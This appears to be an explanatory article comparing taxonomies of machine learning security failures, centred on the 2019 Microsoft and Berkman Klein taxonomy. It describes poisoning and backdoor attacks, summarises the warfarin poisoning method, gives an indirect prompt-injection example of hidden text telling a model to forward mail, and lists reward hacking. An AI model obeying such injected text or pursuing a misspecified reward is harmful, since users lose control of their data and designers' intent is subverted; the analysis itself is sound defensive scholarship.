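# Failure-mode taxonomies of machine learning security risks: how they classify attacks and why no consensus has emerged

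## Failure modes, attacks and what a taxonomy is for

A failure-mode taxonomy of machine learning classifies the ways a machine learning system can go wrong. Some are attacks, in which a person tries to make the system misbehave, and others are accidents. Companies, standards bodies and university groups have published many taxonomies for engineers who design systems, security teams who respond to incidents, and lawyers and regulators who decide what a system must withstand. The best known, published by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2019, first divides failures by whether an adversary caused them. The taxonomies overlap, but the same attack may have different names in different taxonomies or be missing from some.

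Most of the vocabulary is older than machine learning. "Failure mode" is a term from reliability engineering. The attack classes come from computer security, where researchers in the 1990s were already arguing over what a taxonomy of attacks should look like and whether a good one was possible.

### Attacks on a machine learning system

A machine learning system has two phases. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model does well on example data. In use, the trained model receives new inputs and returns outputs. A spam filter, for example, receives a message and labels it spam or legitimate. Many developers retrain their models as new data arrive, so the phases alternate.

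In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data or the process from which a model learns. For example, a spammer who controls thousands of mail accounts could mark spam as legitimate so that the next version of the spam filter lets similar messages through. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A filter with a backdoor might work normally except that it passes every message containing a certain odd phrase. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning, or by editing the finished model's parameters directly if they have access to them. The two terms therefore overlap, since poisoning is a method and a backdoor is one of its possible results.

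Other attacks target the model after it has been trained. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as spammers did in the early 2000s by padding their messages with innocent words. In model extraction, the attacker rebuilds a model by querying it, for instance by sending many sentences to a paid translation service and training a copy on the answers. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. If all the records came from patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, for example a recognisable face from a face-recognition system.

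Prompt injection is specific to language models, which receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its developer or user. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instruction in content that the model reads for the user. For example, an attacker could use white type on a web page to hide an instruction to forward the user's mail.

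A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Descriptions of the attacker's knowledge usually distinguish black-box attacks, which only query the model, from white-box attacks, which rely on knowledge of its algorithm or code. Evasion attacks can be either kind, but extraction is naturally black-box because someone who already has the model has little reason to rebuild it.

Security specialists also sort attacks by what they damage, and their standard scheme is the CIA triad of confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or behaviour without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Extraction and membership inference damage confidentiality, and evasion damages integrity. Poisoning can damage integrity, or availability if a corrupted spam filter rejects so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. Prompt injection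 may damage any of the three, depending on the injected instruction.

A weakness is a type of flaw, such as failing to check the length of an input. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product, such as an unchecked input in one release of a mail server. Weaknesses are listed in the public catalogue CWE, and vulnerabilities in another, CVE.

### Failure modes in reliability engineering

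Failure mode and effects analysis is a procedure for finding out how a design might fail before it does. The US military wrote down a version in 1949, and the aerospace and car industries later adopted it. An analyst goes through a system and asks how each part could fail (the mode), why it would (the cause) and what would follow (the effect). For example, a car's brake hose might rub against a bracket (the cause) and leak (the mode), so that the driver needs a longer distance to stop (the effect). One mode can have several effects and several causes, since age or a bad fitting would also make the hose leak.

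The analyst then scores each entry, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, occurrence and detectability. A high detectability score means the fault is hard to notice in time. Suppose the leak scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detectability. The product, 8 × 3 × 5 = 120, is the risk priority number, and the team works first on the entries with the highest numbers. If a pressure test at the factory lowers the leak's detectability score to 2, its risk priority number falls to 48.

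This arithmetic is crude. The scores are rankings, so an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4, and a trivial fault that happens constantly (2 × 10 × 6) also comes to 120. In security, occurrence is also harder to estimate. An engineer can estimate how often hoses will leak from past leaks, but an attacker looks for the failure that the defenders thought unlikely, and may repeat it thousands of times once it works.

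The separation of cause, mode and effect carries over better. In these terms, poisoning is a cause, a backdoor is closer to a mode, and a loss of confidentiality is an effect. If a scheme lists all three side by side, one incident will fit several categories. The separation also depends on the level of analysis. The leak is a failure mode of the hose, but in an analysis of the whole brake circuit it is a cause, and the mode is loss of pressure. Reliability engineers therefore set the level before they start.

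Computer security had similar distinctions but no settled words for them. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) cites one standard glossary in which a human error puts a fault into a program, and the fault may produce a failure. In a second glossary it cites, the fault causes the error. The paper uses "flaw" for what the first glossary calls a fault, and extends the term to deliberately inserted faults.

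### How a taxonomy differs from a list

The simplest way to organise attacks is to list their names. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, reviewed several such lists, with 24, 39 and 96 terms, and found them unsatisfactory as classifications. The terms overlap. For example, "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that lies dormant until a set moment) both appear, though a virus may contain a logic bomb. Attackers also combine methods, so one attack can fall under several terms. Finally, a list does not show how its items are related.

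A taxonomy divides up a field and states how the parts relate. Landwehr and colleagues argue that it also commits its maker to a theory of the things it classifies, because the categories determine which facts to record and which differences matter. In their own theory, security flaws differ in how they got into the system, at what stage of the system's life, and in which component. They classified 50 documented flaws, mostly in operating systems, in each of these three ways.

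The "how" axis divides flaws into intentional and inadvertent ones because the two may call for different remedies. If most flaws are accidents, spending on code review and testing will find many of them, but hiring more trustworthy programmers may work better against deliberate sabotage. Of the 50 flaws, 32 were inadvertent, ten were malicious, and eight were intentional but not malicious. One of the eight was a flaw that the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, exploited in November 1988. Landwehr and colleagues listed it a second time as a trapdoor, which is a malicious category. They concede that intention is "tricky" to characterise, since a feature added in good faith for remote debugging can also serve as a secret entrance. The axis classifies flaws by the intent of the person who introduced them, whereas the 2019 taxonomy deals with the intent of the attacker, who can exploit an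 honest mistake just as maliciously as a planted flaw.

Howard and Longstaff judged earlier schemes by six tests, which they took from a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso:

- The categories are mutually exclusive, so that an item in one cannot belong to another.
- They are exhaustive, and together cover every case.
- They are unambiguous.
- They are repeatable, so that different people classifying the same item reach the same answer.
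- They are accepted, or at least logical enough that they could be.
- They are useful for understanding the field.

Few schemes do well on all six. The CIA triad is short and easy to remember, but it does not cover an intruder who secretly uses computing power without slowing anyone else down. Landwehr and colleagues kept several categories named "other", which suggests that the named ones were not exhaustive, and they admit that they often could not keep categories separate at the finer levels. An "other" category can still be useful. *A good practice guide of using taxonomies in incident prevention and detection* (2016), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, recommends watching it for growth, because a run of similar incidents there is a sign that the taxonomy needs revising.

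Howard and Longstaff accepted that a taxonomy is an approximation and will have shortcomings. They dealt with the problem of mixed methods by no longer looking for a single class for each attack. In their scheme, an event is an action against a target. An attack adds the tool, the vulnerability and the unauthorised result, and an incident adds the attackers and their objectives. An analyst records each part separately. They derived the scheme mainly from theory, then refined and expanded it through experience of classifying incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, the emergency response body set up after the Worm. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, analysed 4,299 of these incidents from 1989 to 1995. Daigle (2001), in *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, a thesis on whether the US Air Force could use the scheme, found it satisfactory,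 partly on the basis of a questionnaire. Such approval is evidence that people accept the scheme, but repeatability is harder to show because several people must classify the same incidents independently and compare their answers.

In *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997) classified intrusions by technique and result, and derived the categories of result from the CIA triad. They based the scheme on data from a realistic intrusion experiment. Their more consequential choice was to take the viewpoint of the system's owner, whereas earlier schemes, in their view, served the people who develop and sell systems.

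### Bishop and Bailey's objection

That choice of viewpoint matters because, as Bishop and Bailey (1996) had argued the year before in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, a flaw's class can depend on it. Their standard was biology, where all animals of the same species belong in exactly one place in the tree. A taxonomy of vulnerabilities that met this standard would let people count the flaws in each class, recognise new ones, and direct effort to the most common. Bishop and Bailey examined three existing schemes, including two from 1970s operating-system studies, RISOS and Protection Analysis. They showed that each of two security flaws could go into more than one class under every scheme, depending on whose viewpoint was taken and the level of abstraction used to describe the flaw.

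The Internet Worm also exploited a flaw in finger, a program that answered requests for information about a computer's users. Finger copied each request into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. An overlong request spilled into neighbouring memory, carrying the attacker's own instructions, which the computer then ran. Three of the seven RISOS classes correctly describe this flaw, each from a different viewpoint. To the programmer it is "incomplete parameter validation", since the program should have checked the input. To the person sending the request it looks more like a "violable prohibition/limit", a boundary that should have held. At the level of the operating system, which ran instructions that nobody had authorised, one could make a case for inadequate authorisation.

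This problem is more damaging than vague terms, which better definitions can help fix. People classifying a flaw may agree on the definitions and on every fact about it and still put it in different categories. In that case, the taxonomy fails the tests of both exclusiveness and repeatability.

An obvious solution is to fix the level and the viewpoint in advance, as reliability engineers do. Lindqvist and Jonsson fixed the viewpoint. Undercoffer, Joshi and colleagues (2004), in *Using DAML + OIL to classify intrusive behaviours*, were stricter and admitted only features that the target of an attack can observe and measure, because their scheme was meant for intrusion detection software running at or beside the target. This works, but such a scheme has to leave out the attacker's motive, which can't be observed at the target. It usually also has to leave out how a flaw got into the code, which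 is what Landwehr and colleagues most wanted to record. Groups with different jobs will fix different viewpoints, so their schemes will disagree even if each is repeatable on its own terms.

Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, instead broke each vulnerability down into "primitive conditions", small facts about a system that must hold for the vulnerability to exist. The finger flaw needs, among other things, an unchecked input length and memory whose contents the computer will execute. An analyst records which conditions hold and doesn't have to choose one class for the whole vulnerability. Removing a condition may also prevent vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet.

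Whether a taxonomy needs mutually exclusive classes seems to depend on its use. Calculating the share of incidents of a given type requires counting each incident once, but an engineer looking up defences loses nothing if the same attack appears in two places. A library catalogue likewise lists one book under several subjects without becoming less useful. ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, notes that only some theories of classification require classes to be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive.

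Taxonomies can also become outdated. Landwehr and colleagues warned that their examples were old and that the distribution of flaws across their categories might shift as networks and applications became more important. Weber, Karger and Paradkar (2005) looked for a taxonomy to guide developers of code-checking tools, but found the suitable ones badly out of date. In *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, they combined earlier work with incident reports to create a new one.

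## The Microsoft and Berkman Klein taxonomy of 2019

By late 2019 researchers had published hundreds of papers on how machine learning systems fail, often using different words for the same failure. In its statement *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems* (6 December 2019), Microsoft gave this lack of a common terminology as its reason for releasing a taxonomy with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft wrote the taxonomy with David O'Brien, Kendra Albert and Salome Viljoen of Harvard. Microsoft released it alongside a guide to threat modelling and a "bug bar", a table that security staff use to decide how serious a reported flaw is.

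### How the taxonomy was made

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) based *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* mainly on published research, and counted more than 200 papers from the previous two years on adversarial attacks alone. They briefly defined each failure mode and gave an example, usually from the literature. The earlier schemes they cite covered either attacks or accidents, and they wanted one taxonomy to cover both.

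Microsoft and Berkman Klein drafted a first version of the taxonomy in 2018. They revised it after working with security and machine learning teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, a standards organisation and governments to learn how people would use it. When software developers and lawyers saw a machine learning failure, they often mapped it onto a familiar attack such as data exfiltration, in which an intruder copies data out of an organisation.

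That mapping can mislead a security team. An intruder who copies a patient database has to get into it first, and may leave traces in the access logs. Someone who reconstructs patient data by model inversion may be a paying customer sending ordinary queries, so a team looking for a break-in would find nothing. Siva Kumar and colleagues responded by trying to point out where machine learning failures differ from traditional ones. But they give no figures for the finding, and they did not test repeatability in the consultation.

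The authors wrote for software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. Developers were meant to look through the failure modes, then use the threat-modelling guide to find the ones that applied to their own system. Lawyers and policymakers were meant to ask whether existing law covered each kind of harm, which is partly why the authors separated failures by cause. They prescribed no defences, since these depend on the system and the threat model. They called the taxonomy a "living document" and promised to add failure modes as researchers discovered them.

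### The seventeen failure modes

Siva Kumar and colleagues define an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes by trying to subvert the system, whether to make it misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They list eleven intentional and six unintentional modes. For each intentional mode, they also record which part of the CIA triad the attack compromises, whether it is black-box or white-box, and whether the attacker violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation.

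| Kind | Failure mode | What happens | Property compromised | Violates traditional notion of access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 1. Perturbation attack | The attacker alters a query to get a desired response | Integrity | No |
| Intentional | 2. Poisoning attack | The attacker contaminates the training phase | Integrity | No |
| Intentional | 3. Model inversion | The attacker recovers private features through careful queries | Confidentiality | No |
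| Intentional | 4. Membership inference | The attacker finds out whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
| Intentional | 5. Model stealing | The attacker rebuilds the model through queries | Confidentiality | No |
| Intentional | 6. Reprogramming | A crafted query makes the system do a task its creator did not intend | Integrity, availability | No |
| Intentional | 7. Adversarial example in the physical domain | The attacker makes an object that misleads the system | Integrity | No |
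| Intentional | 8. Malicious provider recovering training data | A provider queries a customer's model and recovers the training data | Confidentiality | Yes |
| Intentional | 9. Attacking the supply chain | The attacker tampers with a model that others download | Integrity | Yes |
| Intentional | 10. Backdoor | A provider plants behaviour that a trigger activates | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
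| Intentional | 11. Exploiting software dependencies | The attacker uses a conventional flaw in supporting software | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Yes |
| Unintentional | 1. Reward hacking | The stated reward differs from the intended one, and the system pursues the stated one | Safety | – |
| Unintentional | 2. Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | Safety | – |
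| Unintentional | 3. Distributional shifts | The system cannot adapt to an environment unlike the one in which it was tested | Safety | – |
| Unintentional | 4. Natural adversarial examples | The system fails on an unaltered input that someone found by searching for its errors | Safety | – |
| Unintentional | 5. Common corruption | Tilting, zooming or noise defeats the system | Safety | – |
| Unintentional | 6. Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | Safety | – |

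Nearly all the attacks in the examples are demonstrations by researchers. One exception is the 2016 attack in which Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. In the model-stealing example, researchers needed 1,150 queries and less than ten minutes to recover a model that rated people's credit risk. In the model-inversion example, researchers reconstructed faces from a recognition system well enough for online workers to pick the right person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. The supply-chain example concerns a public collection of models for Caffe, a machine learning toolkit. One model's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, did not match the published value, and 22 models had no hash.

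Reward hacking and side effects concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. In the example of distributional shift, two reinforcement learning systems learned to avoid lava in a simulated world but failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.

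The table's access column lists only yes or no, but the full entries are less definite. For a malicious provider, Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the contract determines whether there is a violation. For a tampered model, they ask whether the host of the model collection has breached a duty of care, and whether a developer who unknowingly uses the model is liable to customers. Other writers later disputed the access column.

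### Poisoning in every field

The entry for poisoning distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim to make the model misclassify specific examples, from indiscriminate attacks, which aim for an effect like denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable.

The main example comes from Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, who attacked models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, from demographic details, genetic data and other medicines. They took 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients. In their set-up, an attacker adds false records *P* to the genuine training data *D*. The developer then trains as usual, choosing the parameters θ that minimise a loss *L* on all the records together. The attacker wants the *P* that gives the resulting model the largest error *W* on genuine records:

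maximise *W*(θ\*) over *P*, where θ\* minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, θ)

Jagielski and colleagues made false records from randomly chosen real ones by replacing each dose with the opposite extreme, so that a high dose became the lowest possible. They then changed one false record at a time in the direction that increased *W*, retrained the model, and repeated this until the error stopped growing. Poisoning 8% of the training data changed the dosage by 75.06% for half of the patients. In one common type of model, poisoning 20% changed it by 139.31% for half of them.

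In the remaining fields, Siva Kumar and colleagues classify poisoning as an attack on integrity and label the warfarin attack black-box. They answer that the attacker does not violate access, because the attacker needs no special privileges and sends bad data through the same channel as any authorised user. This reasoning fits medical data well. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that 59 contributors assembled the warfarin dataset, each supplying 1.7% of it on average. In that paper's experiment, poisoning only 2% of the data, about one contributor's share, raised the median error by 29% and cut the rate of acceptable doses by 21%.

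The taxonomy's main example of an attack on integrity is a poisoning attack that its inventors, Jagielski and colleagues, class as an attack on availability. They call poisoning an availability attack if it spoils predictions indiscriminately, and an integrity attack if it causes specific errors and leaves other predictions alone. They studied only the indiscriminate kind. Siva Kumar and colleagues compare indiscriminate poisoning to denial of service, yet they do not list availability for it. This may be because their definition of availability requires only that authorised parties can access the system. A model that prescribes wrong doses to everyone meets that definition, although a hospital that had to switch it off would probably consider it unavailable.

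The black-box label is also doubtful. The warfarin figures appear to come from an attack with full knowledge of the training data and algorithm, since Jagielski and colleagues treat their black-box tests separately. Even in the black-box tests, the attacker knows the algorithm and lacks only the training data, which makes the attack white-box by the taxonomy's definition. The label's implication that an attacker needs little inside knowledge is still roughly right, because on the warfarin data the same attack did slightly more damage when the attacker prepared it on substitute data.

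### Definitions that do not fit and modes that overlap

Evasion raises a more general problem with integrity. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the machine learning system. In one of their examples of a perturbation attack, someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that a classifier calls a normal scan abnormal. This changes only the query, not the training data, algorithm or model. Integrity is therefore intact under their definition, but their table lists it as the property the attack compromises.

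In the bug bar, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, including Siva Kumar (2019), call perturbation a breach of "model input integrity". That description fits an attacker who tampers with someone else's X-ray, but not a spammer, who is entitled to write whatever message he likes. Defining integrity by the effect on predictions, as Jagielski and colleagues do for poisoning, would be simpler and would cover evasion, because evasion causes a specific wrong answer. But the definition would no longer depend on authorisation, a test that security engineers and lawyers know how to apply.

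Physical adversarial examples overlap with perturbation attacks. The definition of the physical mode, an input that a malicious party sends solely to mislead the system, fits any evasion attack, and only the addition that such inputs can appear in the physical world narrows it. One of the two examples comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, though the taxonomy has it backwards. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle, whereas Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a rifle that it took for a turtle. (For a weapons scanner, the first would be a false alarm and the second a missed gun.)

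The physical attack seems to be a variant of perturbation and not a second failure mode, though there is a technical reason to treat it separately. It is harder to carry out, because ordinary perturbations often stop working when the camera angle or the light changes. Athalye and colleagues therefore calculated the turtle's surface pattern over many simulated views, allowing for lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier called the turtle a rifle 82 times, made some other mistake 16 times, and was right twice.

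The backdoor mode overlaps with the poisoning and supply-chain modes. Siva Kumar and colleagues introduce it by comparing it to a supply-chain attack, and cite the same paper for both. In the backdoor mode a malicious company trains the model, while in the supply-chain mode an outsider tampers with a finished one. A customer who receives a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to tell which of these happened. The malicious company may also plant the trigger by poisoning the training data, which would put the attack under the poisoning mode as well.

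The taxonomy's example of a backdoor is a road-sign classifier that mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs when they carry a special sticker. Suppose investigators find that a car ran a stop sign with an odd sticker on it. If someone had tampered with the model during training, this was a backdoor. If the sticker exploited an ordinary weakness in a model that had not been tampered with, it was a physical adversarial example. The taxonomy's access column separates the two, but investigators at the roadside could not tell them apart. Bishop and Bailey's objection applies here, since the class depends on the observer's viewpoint.

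These overlaps arise because the modes describe different kinds of things. Perturbation and poisoning are methods, membership inference is a result, and the malicious provider is a kind of attacker. This provider recovers training data, which is also the result of model inversion. Landwehr and colleagues had kept such properties on separate axes. The 2019 taxonomy puts them in a single list and has no rules for choosing a mode when an attack fits more than one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count attacks by mode.

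The definition of unintentional failure, "formally correct but completely unsafe", describes reward hacking well, because the system does maximise the reward that its designers wrote down. It does not obviously describe an image classifier that fails in fog, the sort of case listed under common corruption, because the classifier's answer is wrong. A strict reading of the definition excludes common corruption, natural adversarial examples, and ordinary programming errors that no adversary exploits.

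### Causes among the failure modes

Reliability engineers noticed another inconsistency within days. On 15 December, Ladkin (2019) posted a link to the taxonomy in *Failure Modes in ML*, a thread on Bielefeld University's System Safety mailing list, for readers interested in how existing methods of analysis could adapt to new software techniques. Pai (2019) replied the same day that many of the listed modes seemed to be failures of software components built with machine learning. Others were failures of the process used to develop those components, and could cause the first kind. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two.

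Pai did not name the entries, but "incomplete testing" is the clearest example. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, a more realistic danger than an attacker altering the sign. If a self-driving car then crosses the junction without stopping, the failure mode is the failure to stop. The lack of a test with a missing sign is at most a cause, and it may not even be that, since a test would only have revealed the car's behaviour before release, not changed it. In the terms of failure mode and effects analysis, incomplete testing makes a failure harder to detect.

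Distributional shift is a less clear case. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) places the closely related "concept drift", in which the pattern a model learned stops holding, among the technical causes of failure. The lava example could be described either as a cause, the change in the environment, or as a mode, the inability to adapt to that change.

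Treating poor testing as a failure mode can also make sense if the analysis covers the development process, not the product. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) divide machine learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and ask how each could fail. One potential failure in the tenth step, validation, is using an unrepresentative test set, which gives a false sense of reliability. This suggests, in answer to Pai's question, that analysts can record both kinds of failure, but in separate analyses or at separate levels.

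Even then, failure modes are hard to separate from their causes. Schmitt and colleagues describe poor handling of missing values as a potential failure of the data preparation step, but their template lists it as a cause of the failure mode "insufficient data processing". They had also not yet applied the method to a worked case.

Others on the mailing list objected to the taxonomy's ambitions. Jones (2019) suggested the title "A Brief List of Some Failure Modes in Machine Learning". Jones also argued in another message that learned models are essentially programs, and that programs are already known to behave unexpectedly. Hunter (2019) thought it too early to dismiss machine learning failures as software failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic cause that a change to the design or manufacturing process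 can remove. Hunter thought that whether this definition covers machine learning depends partly on whether developers lock the model after validating it or let it keep learning. Ladkin doubted that such failures are always deterministic, because a network's calculations involve enormous numbers of rounding errors.

This dispute continued well after 2019. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that an aviation standards group was divided over whether machine learning models have failure modes at all, as engineers had long been over conventional software. On one view, hardware wears out and breaks, but a program keeps doing what its code specifies, so any fault lies in the design. The European Union's aviation safety regulator accepted that machine learning models can have failure modes, which Pai thought contradicted its position on other software.

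Ladkin also pointed out that AI researchers and safety engineers use the word "safety" differently. The international standards define it as freedom from unacceptable risk. Siva Kumar and colleagues define their three security properties but not "safety of the system". They list it as the property compromised in all six unintentional modes, so the column does not distinguish one of these modes from another. IEC 61508 also uses "integrity" in a sense that Ladkin called "rather odd" and that conflicts with its meaning in security. Siva Kumar and colleagues had tested their vocabulary on developers and lawyers, but safety engineers use some of the same terms differently.

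### What changed in Microsoft's bug bar and threat-modelling guide

Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its software development process because of the taxonomy. Engineers building machine learning systems now had a threat model to work through before deployment, and incident responders had a standard way to classify flaws. The two companion documents, both dated November 2019, show how the taxonomy changed when people had to use it to make decisions.

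The bug bar leaves out all six unintentional modes because Marshall and colleagues restricted it to malicious behaviour that would lead to a security incident or a fix. It has nine rows for the eleven intentional modes. One row, "Backdoored Algorithm from Malicious ML Provider", merges backdoors with the provider who recovers training data, but its description covers only data recovery and omits the hidden trigger that defines a backdoor. Exploiting software dependencies has no row, probably because the document supplements an existing bug bar that would already cover conventional flaws such as buffer overflows.

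Some modes also changed meaning. In the taxonomy, reprogramming involves a specially crafted query, and the example is an image classifier that researchers repurposed to count squares. Marshall and colleagues keep that definition almost word for word, but their example is a face-recognition service with weak access controls that outsiders build into a harmful app, such as a deepfake generator. The outsiders use the service as it is, without reprogramming it. One of the examples of poisoning begins with an attacker breaking into a data provider's website through a flaw in its database queries. That violates access by any traditional standard, although the taxonomy classifies poisoning as involving no such violation.

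*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) keeps all eleven modes but splits perturbation into four variants and poisoning into two. It also gives each attack a severity and a "traditional parallel", a comparable attack on ordinary software. One frequent parallel is elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains powers that the system's owner did not grant.

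| Attack in the guide | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation to obtain a chosen wrong answer (two variants) | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Perturbation to obtain any wrong answer, or to lower the model's confidence (two variants) | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Targeted poisoning | A compromised computer through which the attacker stays on the network | Critical |
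| Indiscriminate poisoning | Denial of service by an authenticated user | Important |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert disclosure of information | Important, or critical for sensitive or personal data |
| Membership inference | Data privacy | None, as a privacy issue |
| Model stealing | Read-only tampering or disclosure of valuable information | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |
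| Reprogramming | None, as a case of abuse | Important to critical |
| Physical adversarial example | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Targeted disclosure of information | Important for personal data, otherwise moderate |
| Supply chain | Compromise of a third-party component | Critical |
| Backdoor | Compromise of a third-party security component or an update mechanism | Critical |
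| Software dependencies | Compromised open-source component, web server flaw | Variable, up to critical |

The column of parallels is a little surprising, because the group that wrote it includes Siva Kumar, who with colleagues had treated mapping machine learning failures onto familiar attacks as a habit to correct. But the two aims are compatible. A comparison with a known type of attack helps an incident responder decide quickly whether to wake a colleague, even if the mechanism is different.

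The parallels also bring back availability, which was missing from the taxonomy. Half of the perturbation variants and one of the two kinds of poisoning resemble denial of service, so by this account they harm availability. Within each of these modes, severity depends on what the attacker achieves. The threat is critical if the attacker can choose the model's answer, and important if the attacker can only make it wrong. Classifying attacks by method was therefore too coarse for deciding how urgently to respond.

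The two companion documents treat membership inference differently. The guide classifies it as "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leaves any response to the privacy team, while the bug bar, which is for sorting security issues, has a row for it. Both documents also repeat an example from the taxonomy in which researchers predict a patient's main medical procedure from age, gender and hospital. The example does not fit the definition of membership inference, because it infers a fact about a patient and not whether a record was in the training data. Microsoft published this mismatch three times, which suggests that readers were not checking the examples against the definitions very closely.

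### Adoption outside Microsoft

The taxonomy is available as a set of machine-readable labels in MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information between security teams. An analyst can attach the label "poisoning attack" to a report, and another organisation's software can recognise it. The MISP version keeps the division by intent, all seventeen modes and the answers on access, but omits the CIA properties and the examples. It also mistakenly uses the description of reprogramming for physical adversarial examples. The labels let organisations share incidents under common names, but their availability does not show that analysts use them.

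The taxonomy also reached the US government. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, included recommended practices in its final report of March 2021. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a version of that text, divides failures into intentional and unintentional ones and refers readers to Siva Kumar and colleagues for eleven categories of attack. It recommends that national security agencies address both kinds of failure and keep their threat models up to date. Siva Kumar and colleagues had hoped policymakers would use the taxonomy in this way, but this use was not entirely independent, since Horvitz, who chaired this part of the commission's work, was also Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

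Horvitz and colleagues treat the list as incomplete. They name four of the six unintentional modes as examples, leaving out common corruption and incomplete testing. They then add failures that arise when AI systems developed and tested separately interact in unexpected ways, as might happen when an agency connects its systems to an ally's. None of the seventeen modes describes such a failure, and Microsoft later wrote separate taxonomies for AI agents.

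## Classifications derived from threat models and system designs

Siva Kumar and colleagues gathered their failure modes from published papers. Other researchers started with the choices open to an attacker, or with a diagram of the system, and worked out which attacks were possible. This method can also produce categories for attacks that nobody has carried out yet.

### Three axes for attacks on a detector

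Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their example an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or an intrusion. They classified attacks on it along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or analyses the finished model.
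- Security violation: an integrity attack gets intrusions labelled as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack concerns any input of a broad class. This axis is a continuum.

Three axes with two options each give eight categories. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates all eight with attacks on a spam filter.

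| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any of several spam messages | Train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one person's inbox with replies |
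| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes with replies |

As an example of the first cell, suppose a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur treats the two messages as identical. If it learns that the harmless version is legitimate, it will let the advertisement through too.

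The axes also determine the structure of a game between attacker and defender. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. In an exploratory attack, the attacker then chooses only the inputs to the trained model, and in a causative attack, the attacker also chooses some of the training data. The other two axes determine how much the defender loses from each error. In a targeted integrity attack, for example, the defender loses heavily from a few missed intrusions and little from other errors.

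These differences between the cells also call for different defences. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested regularisation against causative attacks, because it penalises complicated models and so limits the influence of odd training data, and hiding information about the model against exploratory attacks. They called this part of their work speculative, but it shows an advantage of the table over a plain list, since one defence can apply to a whole row.

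The exploratory availability cells are the weakest. In the spam example, the attacker sends spam with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the victim receives a flood of bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints. None of these is spam, so the learned model makes no mistake when the filter delivers them. Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks on learning components that fit these cells, and cited ordinary denial of service instead. They suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to shut a system down. They also described a hypothetical attack that would fit, in which someone sends many messages with pictures to a filter whose image analysis is slow.

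A more serious limitation of the integrity axis is that it assumes the model separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Barreno and colleagues restricted their 2010 analysis to such two-way decisions. Errors such as a wrong dose of warfarin or a mistranslated sentence don't fit this axis because they are neither missed intrusions nor false alarms.

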